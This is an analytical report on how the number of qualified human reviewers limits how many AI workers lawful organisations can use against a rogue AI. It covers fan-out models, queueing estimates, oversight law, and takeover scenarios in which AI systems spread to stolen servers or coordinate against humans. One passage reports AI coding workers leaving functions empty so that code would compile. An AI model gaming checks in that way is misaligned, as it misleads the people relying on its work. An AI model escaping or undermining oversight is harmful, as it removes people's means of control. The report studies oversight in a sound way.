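# Human review capacity as a limit on how much AI labour legitimate actors can use

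## The argument, and why legitimate actors keep humans in the decision

Human review capacity is the amount of AI work that an organisation's qualified staff can check and approve in a given time. Companies and governments now hand AI systems whole tasks, such as writing software or tracing a break-in on a computer network. They can run many copies of one system if they have the computers, but they cannot copy the people who understand the work well enough to approve it. Where an AI system must wait for a person's approval before acting, the supply of those people can limit how much AI labour an organisation uses, however many computers it owns.

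Limits on human review capacity matter to a long-running argument about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' and operators' intentions and outside their control. This report calls those on the other side legitimate actors, meaning governments, companies and other bodies that use AI lawfully and answer for what their AI does. Several writers have found hope in the possibility that legitimate actors hold nearly all the world's computing power, but that hope depends on whether they can use it.

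### From computers to usable AI workers

Computing power, or compute, determines how many instances of an AI system can run at once. An AI worker, here, is one running instance doing a task. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, assumed that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The inputs come from a forecasting model and could be far off, but the number of copies would be very large even if they were.

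A rogue AI starts with only the computers it can steal, rent or persuade people to provide. Legitimate actors start with nearly all the others, so they should be able to run many more AI workers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the simplest version of the hopeful argument. Posting as paulfchristiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, he supposed that humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't do what its operators intend, controls the other 1%. He then imagined the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI. If every strategy open to the AI has a counterpart that a human group of similar size can use, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence over the future as the AI, leaving humans with about 99% of it. Karnofsky reached a looser version in *Success without dignity* (2023). If aligning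 human-level AI takes few resources, he argued, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and use their numbers to push through monitoring and standards that keep misaligned systems rare. He conceded that heavily outnumbered misaligned AIs might still cause a catastrophe, but thought optimism was the right default from that point.

Both arguments are based on counting resources, and they run into trouble when the defender's AI workers need permission to act. A reviewer is a person qualified and authorised to approve, reject or correct an AI worker's action. A gated action is one that is not allowed to take effect until a human approves it. Fan-out is the number of AI workers that one reviewer can direct at once. Review capacity is the fan-out multiplied by the number of reviewers on duty, which gives the most AI workers that the organisation can use under approval.

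An electricity company might have enough compute for 1,000 AI workers but only five reviewers on duty. If each reviewer can keep up with 20 workers, the company can use 100. The other 900 can read logs and draft repair plans, but those plans have to wait for review. If a rogue AI inside the company's network runs 50 workers without human approval, the company outnumbers it 20 to 1 in total workers but only 2 to 1 in workers it can use. Buying more computers would improve only the first ratio. At the same 20 workers per reviewer, 300 million AI copies would need 15 million reviewers on duty at any moment.

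The limit in that example applies only to work that needs approval, and a good deal of useful defensive work, such as searching one's own code for flaws, may not need any. The example also assumes that the rogue AI has perfect control over its own 50 workers.

### Approving, watching and answering afterwards

People use "human oversight" for arrangements that allow very different amounts of AI labour. Under prior approval, which engineers call "human in the loop", the AI worker proposes an action and waits for a reviewer to approve it. Under monitoring, or "human on the loop", the AI worker acts while a person watches and can stop it. An organisation can also let its AI workers act unwatched and answer for the results later, through audits, refunds or lawsuits.

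Only prior approval sets a hard limit. In the electricity company, requests from any AI workers beyond the first hundred join a queue that grows all day. If the company switches to monitoring, it can start all 1,000 at once, but each reviewer then watches 200 workers instead of 20 and is less likely to notice a bad action in time. Nothing physically prevents management from accepting more missed errors. When humans only answer for actions afterwards, the only limit is how much the organisation is willing to pay in damages.

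The boundary between approval and monitoring is not always sharp. A rule that lets an action go ahead unless somebody objects within ten minutes works like monitoring, even though it looks like approval on an organisation chart.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) classifies the roles humans play in running AI systems by whether the person is a necessary link in the normal chain of decision. According to the paper, a human overseer must be able to monitor and intervene, but is not a necessary link and need not take part in every decision. The paper adds that well-run monitoring may protect people better than a formal approval step.

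There is some evidence that formal human approval can fail as a check on AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of AI oversight, cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament ruptures from scans. Of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance, 45.5% were due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a qualified person with the scan in view may therefore not check the output properly, so an approval requirement can limit how much AI labour is used without providing the safety that justified the limit.

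### What the law compels

Organisations keep humans in the decision because of the law, liability, fear of breaking their own systems, and distrust of the AI's goals. The law is the most visible of these reasons, but it requires less than one might expect.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the usual example. It requires providers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to do it. Both papers read Article 14 as it is written, giving overseers the power to intervene without requiring them to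 approve each action.

The only use for which Article 14 requires human confirmation before action is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before the user may act on it, although the Act allows for exceptions in policing and border control.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The stated reasons included delays to technical standards and national authorities. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The regulation also narrows what counts as a "safety component", one of the routes by which a system becomes high-risk, to exclude AI used only for things like user assistance,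 performance optimisation or automation. A recital of the original Act already excluded components used solely for cybersecurity from that category, and the Act does not cover military or national-security uses at all. An AI system that defends a company's network is therefore probably outside Article 14 even after 2027.

European data-protection law comes closer to requiring approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* reads it as calling for a person to take part in making the decision. But Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals, such as the refusal of a loan. Disconnecting an infected server from the network would not normally qualify.

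The 2023 text of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department repeated this wording when it announced the text, along with a duty on those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. According to an annotated version from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the 2023 revision did not change the wording on human judgment. "Appropriate" is broad enough that a commander could exercise judgment by approving each strike or by setting the conditions under which a weapon may fire. The directive expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it does not require sign-off for a cyber operation, though other military rules may well do so.

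The law gets much stricter once a defender acts outside its own network. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act make it a crime to enter a computer without authority, and neither has an exception for victims who hack back. If a rogue AI is running on ten thousand stolen machines, the owners can agree to a clean-up, but a private defender may not start one without permission.

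Governments can access private computers with a court's permission. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to access hundreds of privately owned email servers in the United States and delete back doors that intruders had left on them. Microsoft has used civil court orders to seize internet domains through which criminals controlled networks of infected machines.

A court order is a human approval, but unlike a reviewer, the judge authorises an operation rather than each deletion within it. A defender may lose days waiting for the order, but once the judge signs it, any number of AI workers could carry out the work it covers.

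The law requires human approval of individual actions in a few cases, chiefly when a decision affects an identifiable person. It also requires authorisation for whole operations on other people's machines. When a bank or ministry isolates its own servers or resets its own staff's passwords, approval is mostly optional. Management could drop the rule at any time, but its reasons for adopting it would remain.

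### Liability, damage and distrust

Liability is the reason most closely tied to law. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) note that the people or companies controlling a defensive AI must obey the law and are liable if they do not, and infer that the AI effectively could not operate outside the law either. Liability also matters for lawful actions. A hosting company whose AI worker disconnects a paying customer by mistake may owe that customer money, whether or not any statute required a sign-off. If the customer makes a legal claim, it helps the company to have a named employee who reviewed the evidence and agreed. Although liability applies after the action, firms protect themselves by requiring human approval beforehand.

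The damage a mistake can do is another reason to keep humans in the decision. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine content update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to catch intruders. A defect in the update crashed the machines that received it and stopped them from restarting normally. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines were affected. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike.

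A defender with privileged access to millions of machines acted on all of them at once, with no attacker involved. It did so because attackers change their methods quickly and defenders want new detection rules in place before they do. An AI worker with authority to quarantine machines or rewrite firewall rules would have the same kind of reach, and thousands of AI workers would have it in as many places.

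The outage is weaker evidence for human approval than it first appears. CrowdStrike's automated checks had passed the faulty file, and a person reading it might well have missed the error too. Sending the update to a small group of machines first would have exposed the fault within minutes. The outage does support having some barrier between a decision and its full effect. Organisations often choose a human approver as that barrier because they already have one.

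Of the reasons to keep humans in the decision, distrust of the AI's aims is the most specific to AI labour. A defender can test an update on a few machines, but has no equally simple test for whether an AI worker means to do what it was told. In one scenario in Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, AIs all over the world coordinate against humans, and they include most of the AIs that humans were trying to use for help. An unreliable AI worker in that setting would have to be counted among the defender's opponents, so adding more workers without checks could make the defender's position worse.

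How long this reason lasts depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. *Success without dignity* says that aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be easy or "fiendishly hard". If it is easy, a defender could eventually stop checking its AI workers' motives and would have only the more ordinary worries about errors and lawsuits. If it is hard, human approval is one of the defender's few protections, and perhaps a poor one if the AI worker knows more about the action than the reviewer does.

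### Who has stated the asymmetry

Of these writers, otto.barten and Martin state the asymmetry most directly. A defensive AI must stay within the law, while an offensive one can spread to any server it can break into, hire people with money from hacked accounts and manipulate others into helping. They find a legal limit for each body that might operate a defensive AI. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. A police force can act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on its own territory. Armies and secret services have more freedom abroad, but a discovered operation may look like an act of war. They also consider an AI that has taken over the functions of a state, which would have the widest legal powers and might need its own democratic mandate.

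They also list the defender's advantages, which are lawful access to money and staff, public credibility, and the cooperation of the authorities. They conclude that the balance is uncertain, and they call their table of which side has the advantage in each domain speculative.

Their asymmetry concerns which actions a defender may take, whereas the review limit restricts how many it can take at once and would remain even if every action were legal. In their worked example, a logistics AI quietly plants copies of its core processes in ancillary systems and exploits minor flaws to gain low-level access to industrial control systems at partner warehouses. Monitoring tools raise alerts, decision-support software lays out the options at a crisis centre, and human operators begin containment before the AI can consolidate its hold. The operators are always fast enough, which may be reasonable with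 one rogue system and one crisis centre, but the example omits how long the human decision takes and how many decisions the centre could handle in a day.

An older and more general version appears in the comments under paulfchristiano's essay. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, argued there that an AI which defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. It will therefore do worse than an AI that plans for itself, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. The reply was that the user need not approve anything so specific, and could just tell the AI to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it. Review capacity matters a great deal if legitimate actors have to judge the individual steps, but hardly matters if they can safely give orders that broad, because one decision could then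 set a great many AI workers going.

The essay lists eleven ways the hopeful argument could fail. In the last, humans put only part of their resources into influencing the future because they also want other things, such as consumption today. If the AI puts in all of its 1% of resources and humans put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with nearer 10% of the influence than 1%. A shortage of reviewers would shrink the human share in the same way. But the essay also gives the best answer to any such argument: a large majority does not have to match a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from acting. This may require little review capacity, since shutting down one data centre may take a single approval.

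Steven Byrnes asked in the title of a 2022 post what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs (AI systems with general, human-like abilities). As Karnofsky reads the post in *Success without dignity*, Byrnes assumes that there are fairly simple ways to cause mass destruction and that only draconian plans would stop them. If so, defenders would be slow to approve the measures they needed. Karnofsky doubts the premise. He notes that some people have wanted widespread destruction even if it harmed them too, but none has managed it on that scale. He also argues that aligned AIs working throughout the economy would make it harder for a misaligned one to acquire resources. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that attackers' advantages would bring catastrophe even when aligned AIs greatly outnumber misaligned ones.

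That estimate is about AIs that are running and at work. In an earlier essay, Karnofsky describes the opposite situation, in which cautious humans let human-level AI use only a tiny portion of the available computers. He thinks that world would be dangerous too, because a single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself would face little competition and have plenty of hardware to expand into. He was describing deliberate restraint, but legitimate actors who own the hardware and lack the reviewers to put AI workers on it could end up in much the same situation unintentionally.

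## How many AI workers one reviewer can direct

How scarce reviewers are depends on how many AI workers each can direct. Robotics researchers have worked on a version of this question since the early 2000s, when a single unmanned vehicle needed several people to run it and the US Defense Department hoped to have one person run several vehicles. The term fan-out comes from this research, and the formulas need only small changes to fit AI workers.

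### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used "neglect time" (NT) for how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then spends getting the robot going again. They wrote "interaction effort" because nobody can directly time a person's thinking, but later papers use time.

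Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect followed by interaction, so it takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time. Fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the whole:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT

A robot that runs alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention uses a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can run ten of them.

Neglect time turned out to be hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried putting a simulated robot in a random place with a random goal and timing how long it ran before getting stuck. The results were consistently too high. Real users saw dead ends coming and redirected the robot early, and they often gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Their formula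 is:

FO = AT / IT

The two formulas differ only in how they treat the interaction itself. If a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it, as a car keeps moving while the driver steers, AT equals NT + IT and the formulas agree. If it stops, as a factory robot does during a day of set-up before running for days or months, AT equals NT and the second formula gives a fan-out that is lower by exactly one. An AI worker that pauses for approval also stops, but a difference of one hardly matters when fan-out is in the tens.

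Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The operator looks over all the robots and picks the one that most needs attention, recalls what that robot was doing, works out what to do about its problem, and enters the command. In their experience, entering the command was a minor part of the total when there were several robots. A reviewer of AI workers goes through the same steps: choosing a request, recalling the task behind it, judging the proposed action, and clicking a button. Improving the button would therefore save very little of the reviewer's time.

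Choosing a robot and recalling its situation should both take longer as the number of robots grows. The formulas treat interaction time as fixed, so they are likely to overestimate how many robots one person can direct when the team is large.

Another way to find fan-out is to keep adding robots and measure performance. Performance should rise until the operator has no attention left, and then level off. Olsen and Wood called this the fan-out plateau, and they thought performance might fall beyond it if the surplus robots kept needing attention. But performance can also level off because there is no work left for more robots to do. For example, a task with two targets needs at most two robots. In early trials, when every robot started in the same corner, crowding kept most of them from being used, no matter how able the operator was. Fifty AI workers assigned to one small software bug would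 have the same problem, and hiring more reviewers would not help.

### What operators managed in experiments

Olsen and Wood tested their formula with races through simulated mazes. Eight people at a time each received 18 robots and had to find ten hidden targets. The fastest won cash prizes, because some paid volunteers in earlier trials had barely tried. Olsen and Wood expected no one to be able to handle all 18 robots, so they used the average number in motion as their estimate of fan-out. The table gives the averages for three types of robot.

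| Robot | Behaviour at an obstacle | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and keeps trying to get closer | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plan | Plans a route around obstacles within sensor range | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

The number of robots one person can run at once, called fan-out, depends on the robots, their surroundings and the display. With the same controls, better robots more than tripled fan-out. A less cluttered maze nearly doubled it again for the best robots, while a display that forced people to scroll reduced it for all three types of robot.

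The races also gave the formula a fair amount of support. All three robots had the same controls, so dividing activity time by fan-out should give roughly the same interaction effort for each. In the first race the results ranged from 2.77 to 3.06 and did not differ statistically significantly. But on the smaller display, the simple robots needed noticeably more effort than the others. Fan-out there was barely above one, and people spent nearly all their time entering commands rather than planning.

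Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, looked for the plateau directly. Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze that "blew up" after eight minutes. To pick up an object, the operator also had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video. Operators collected more objects as teams grew to six robots, and then the number levelled off. But teams of six and eight also left more robots behind in the maze than teams of two and four. Taking both objects collected and robots lost into account, the best team size was between four and six robots.

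None of the four prediction methods that Crandall and Cummings tried consistently gave that answer. Olsen and Goodrich's formula produced a higher fan-out the more robots a person already had. People with only two robots changed routes whenever a robot seemed to behave oddly, which shortened neglect time. People with eight left each robot alone for longer. Similarly, a company that timed how often its engineers checked on two AI workers could wrongly conclude that the engineers couldn't handle more.

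Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell thought the formula left out waiting. In their account, a vehicle that needs attention may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both kinds of waiting time (WT) to the denominator:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

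If the robot that runs for nine minutes and needs one minute of attention also waits one minute in each cycle, the predicted number of robots one operator can handle falls from ten to 5.5.

They tested the idea on 12 people, most of them with piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Every participant flew two half-hour missions, one with seven unexpected events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software offered four levels of help, ranging from showing the schedule as a table of text to arming and firing weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The operators still had to decide whether each attack was appropriate and to change routes when plans failed.

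In the busier missions, including waiting time lowered predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help. The smallest drop came with the most automated version, in which operators stepped in only for exceptions. Operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter missions and 72% in the busier ones. These shares also include the time an aircraft waited while the operator was dealing with it. Operators did especially badly with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft.

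The percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software. Everyone also had four aircraft, so the experiment changed a formula's prediction but did not test how many aircraft each person could have flown. In Crandall and Cummings's comparison, the formula with waiting times gave predictions that were steadier than the original's but lower than the four to six robots people actually managed.

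An aircraft that waits for instructions may fly into enemy fire, but an AI worker that pauses for approval usually loses only time. Subtracting its wait from the reviewer's capacity therefore understates that capacity. A reviewer is also less likely to overlook the worker's request, because it stays on a list until somebody answers. The biggest loss in the experiment is thus more relevant to monitoring AI workers than to approving their actions in advance.

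More recently, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace the problem to neglect time, which they split into how long a robot can work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. They argue that the robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In their study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. Perkins's doctoral dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), reports that the new model predicted fan-out more accurately across three experiments.

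On this view, more capable AI workers will raise fan-out only if reviewers learn how far to trust them. An engineer who keeps interrupting a capable AI worker wastes some of its ability, and one who trusts it too much finds out late that it has gone wrong.

### From robots to AI workers

For AI workers it is easier to count requests than to time neglect. Suppose that a reviewer spends a share *u* of each hour on duty dealing with requests, and that each request takes *t* hours. *u* is the reviewer's utilisation and *t* is the review time. The reviewer can then answer u/t requests per hour. If each AI worker sends *a* requests per hour, the number of workers that one reviewer can direct is:

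k = u / (a t)

Reviewers' utilisation has to stay well below 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators who were busy for more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Those studies looked at people supervising automated systems, so the threshold may not be exactly the same for reading code or firewall rules. But 70% is a reasonable planning figure that leaves some time for breaks, handovers and unexpectedly difficult requests. Reviewers who exceed it may still answer every request, but with more mistakes.

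If each AI worker sends one request an hour, and each request takes three minutes (0.05 hours) to review, a reviewer at 70% utilisation can direct k = 0.7 / (1 × 0.05) = 14 workers.

The robot formula gives the same result once utilisation is included. In each hour the AI worker runs alone for 57 minutes and takes up three minutes of the reviewer's time, so FO = 60/3 = 20, and 70% of 20 is 14. At this rate, the electricity company's 20 workers per reviewer would take up all of each reviewer's working day. At 70% utilisation, its five reviewers could direct 70 workers instead of 100.

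The request rate depends partly on the AI system and partly on the organisation's rules. A bank that requires approval for every change to a live database will get more requests from the same system than one that requires it only for deletions. Review time also varies. A reviewer may need 20 seconds to approve a password reset but an hour to approve a change in how a power station responds to faults. The average review time doesn't show this variation, and a few long reviews can take up much of a day.

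Faster AI workers lower *k*. If the same system runs twice as fast and needs approval at the same points in its work, each worker sends two requests an hour instead of one, and one reviewer can direct only seven workers. The reviewer still approves 14 requests an hour, so the seven fast workers get as much approved work done as the 14 slow ones. The organisation saves hardware but gets no more output unless the faster system also needs fewer approvals per task or makes requests that are quicker to check.

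Olsen and Wood found that people could direct fewer robots when the robots moved faster. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. For the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62. The faster robots hit obstacles sooner, but the person directing them was no quicker. Olsen and Goodrich had already pointed out that a designer can raise neglect time just by slowing the robot down. A high fan-out may therefore mean only that the workers are slow, so the number of workers should always be read together with the amount of work they do.

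Longer tasks raise *k* if review time stays the same. An AI worker that needs approval only once in eight hours has a request rate of 0.125 per hour. If the review still took three minutes, one reviewer could direct 112 such workers. But the reviewer now has eight hours of work to check and has probably forgotten what the task was about. If the review takes 24 minutes, *k* falls back to 14. If it takes 40 minutes, *k* is about eight, lower than when the worker asked every hour.

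The number of AI workers one reviewer can direct depends on whether review time grows more slowly than the task. It does for work that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as finding the one wrong setting that keeps a server from starting. For a long report whose claims must each be checked, review time may grow about as fast as the work. Reviewing late can also waste more work if the reviewer rejects the result, since eight hours of work may depend on a mistake made in the first hour.

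### Waiting for a reviewer

Reviewers can have enough time on average and still fall behind, because requests arrive unevenly. Two may come in the same minute and then none for a quarter of an hour. A reviewer cannot save the idle time for later, so queues form well before utilisation reaches 100%.

Queueing theory gives a simple estimate for one reviewer who answers requests in the order they arrive. It assumes that requests come at random at a steady average rate and that review times vary randomly around *t*. Let *W* be the mean wait before a review starts. A new request has to wait for the requests ahead of it, each of which takes *t* on average. The average number ahead is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one stays in the system, which is W + t. The arrival rate multiplied by *t* is simply the utilisation, so W = u(W + t). Solving for *W* gives:

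W = t u / (1 − u)

With three-minute reviews and one request per worker per hour, the results are:

| Utilisation | AI workers per reviewer | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 16 | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 18 | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 57 minutes |

Going from 14 workers to 19 increases the number in use by about a third but makes the average wait eight times as long. A manager who looks only at the middle column would underestimate the downside of adding those five workers.

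The model is crude. If every review took exactly three minutes, the mean wait would be half as long. If requests came in bursts, as they would when many AI workers noticed the same fault at once, the wait would be longer. The formula also treats the request rate as fixed, which fits AI workers that do other work while they wait. Workers that stop send no new requests until they have an answer, so the queue cannot grow without limit, but the organisation is paying for idle computers.

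How an organisation arranges its reviewers greatly affects how long requests wait. If each of the electricity company's five reviewers takes requests only from their own 14 workers, the average wait is seven minutes. If all 70 workers send requests to one shared list and the next free reviewer takes the oldest, the same model extended to five reviewers gives an average wait of about 45 seconds. The reviewers do the same amount of work, but none sits idle while requests pile up for a colleague.

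Specialisation can leave requests waiting even when other reviewers are free. If only one of the five reviewers understands the equipment that controls substations, requests about it have to wait for that person. If these requests keep the specialist busy 95% of the time, they will wait almost an hour on average. Specialists may be faster, though. One who needs two minutes per request instead of three can direct 21 AI workers at 70% utilisation rather than 14. A company might accept longer waits in return for this extra capacity, and it has to accept them for decisions that only the specialist is qualified to make.

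The evidence that pooling helps in practice is weaker than the arithmetic for it. *Modeling Teamwork of Multi-Human Multi-Agent Teams* (Gao, 2013) describes an experiment in which pairs of operators used 24 simulated rescue robots to search for victims. Some pairs shared all 24, while in others each operator took 12. Those who shared rated their workload lower and seemed to cover for each other, but they did not perform significantly better. They also spent more time talking, which the queue model leaves out. The talking may have helped, since sharing pairs that communicated more tended to make fewer errors.

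### Ratios reported from software work

The operator experiments mostly found fan-outs below ten. Software companies now report far more AI workers per person, though their figures measure different things.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept crashing it. Sumner moved it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. He thought this would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. Using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, each a loop in which AI workers wrote, checked and corrected code. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. The new version seems to be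 in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code program and concluded that Bun in Rust was running on millions of devices.

The 50 workflows did not all run at once. In the stages Sumner describes in most detail, 64 AI workers ran at the same time, so the ratio was about 64 to one. But when the workers were fixing compiler errors, half of them were checking other AI workers' output. They ran in 16 groups of four, in which one worker wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it and one applied the corrections.

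Sumner monitored the workflows, read samples of the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. He did not approve the AI workers' changes one by one. The rewrite added more than a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have meant reading over 60 lines a minute, day and night. Two minutes into the first full run, AI workers began using commands that interfered with one another's unsaved work. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid those commands, and the correction applied to every worker at once. Later, some workers made the code compile by leaving functions empty. He added a rule telling the AI reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify a workaround, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

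He could work this way because Bun already had an unusually good automatic test. Its test suite contained about a million assertions, each a check that the program does what it should. The suite was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. For most changes, a reviewer would have had to check whether the new code behaved like the old code, and the tests could do this without taking up Sumner's time. Two days after the first full run on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. In terms of the formula, the tests greatly reduced the number of requests per worker that reached a human.

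Sumner also made some of the important decisions in advance. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate patterns from one language into the other, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. A new product has no old version to compare against, so an engineer would have to judge much more of the work directly. Mistakes in the Rust code also stayed in a separate copy until he merged it, while mistakes by an AI worker changing settings on a live network would go straight into that network.

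Anthropic's figures for its whole research operation are larger and harder to interpret. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system later reviewed the agents' activity and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those transcripts a week went to humans.

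At 50 cases a week, a given agent would come to a person's attention this way about once every 600 weeks. If each case took an hour and nothing else needed human time, the formula would allow one reviewer, always on duty, to direct about 70,000 agents. That figure is absurdly high because it treats those 50 cases as the only human involvement. Engineers also set the agents' tasks, answer their questions and check their results. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, which means, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

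Dividing 30,000 by the number of engineers would not give a fan-out either. Olsen and Wood counted only robots that were making progress, and an operator was past the plateau if another robot added nothing. A count of running agents may include agents that are stuck, repeating each other's work or only checking other agents. To measure fan-out, Anthropic would have to vary the number of agents per engineer and see where the amount of good work stopped rising, as Crandall and Cummings did with two to eight robots. It would also need to record how long each request took and how busy the engineers were.

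OpenAI has published a figure closer to a request rate. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that over half of the company's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. That is at least one intervention for every two tasks, or one per 8 to 16 hours of an AI worker's time. If each intervention took a person half an hour, a reviewer at 70% utilisation could direct at most 11 workers on four-hour tasks, or 22 on eight-hour ones. The half-hour is an assumption, and the true limit could be lower because some tasks may have needed help several times and the figure excludes failed tasks.

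## How the limit reduces a compute advantage

Christiano and Karnofsky both took comfort in the number of AI workers that legitimate actors could run. Under an approval rule, those actors can use only the smaller number that reviewers can direct.

### The effective advantage

Let *N* be the number of AI workers that legitimate actors have the compute to run, and *R* the number that the rogue AI runs. The nominal advantage is N/R. With *H* reviewers on duty, review capacity is kH. The number of workers in use is the smaller of *N* and kH, written min(N, kH), and the effective advantage is:

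effective advantage = min(N, kH) / R

The following example uses illustrative inputs. Legitimate actors have enough compute for 1,000,000 AI workers and have 10,000 reviewers on duty, while a rogue AI runs 20,000 workers. As before, each worker makes one request per hour, each review takes three minutes and reviewers work at 70% utilisation, so one reviewer can handle the requests of 14 workers (k = 14).

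The nominal advantage is 1,000,000/20,000, or 50 to 1. But the reviewers can direct only 14 × 10,000 = 140,000 workers, which leaves no one to review the other 860,000 that the compute could run. The effective advantage is therefore 140,000/20,000, or 7 to 1.

The rogue AI is also much closer to parity than the nominal figure suggests. To match every worker that legitimate actors could run, it would have to double in size between five and six times. To match the 140,000 they can use, it needs just under three doublings. (The formula counts all the rogue AI's workers as effective, which is generous to it.)

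Using all the compute would take 1,000,000/14, or about 71,400, reviewers on duty at any moment. The number employed has to be higher, because staffing one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. The 10,000 posts in the example therefore require 42,000 reviewers, and 71,400 posts would require about 300,000.

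The number of AI workers that legitimate actors can direct depends on how many reviewers are on duty at once. If they employed only 10,000 reviewers in total, they could keep about 2,400 on duty around the clock. Those reviewers could direct about 33,000 AI workers, an advantage of less than 2 to 1 over the rogue AI. If all 10,000 worked the same day shift, the advantage would be 7 to 1 for 40 hours a week, but nobody would be on duty to approve work against the rogue AI for the other 128 hours.

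When there are too few reviewers to use all the compute, substituting k = u/(at) gives an advantage of uH/(atR), which does not depend on *N*. In the table, the example's inputs vary, but the rogue AI always has 20,000 workers.

| Change to the example | Workers per reviewer | AI workers in use | Effective advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 140,000 | 7 to 1 |
| Two requests per worker per hour | 7 | 70,000 | 3.5 to 1 |
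| One request per worker every ten hours | 140 | 1,000,000 | 50 to 1 |
| Reviews take one minute | 42 | 420,000 | 21 to 1 |
| Reviews take 15 minutes | 2.8 | 28,000 | 1.4 to 1 |
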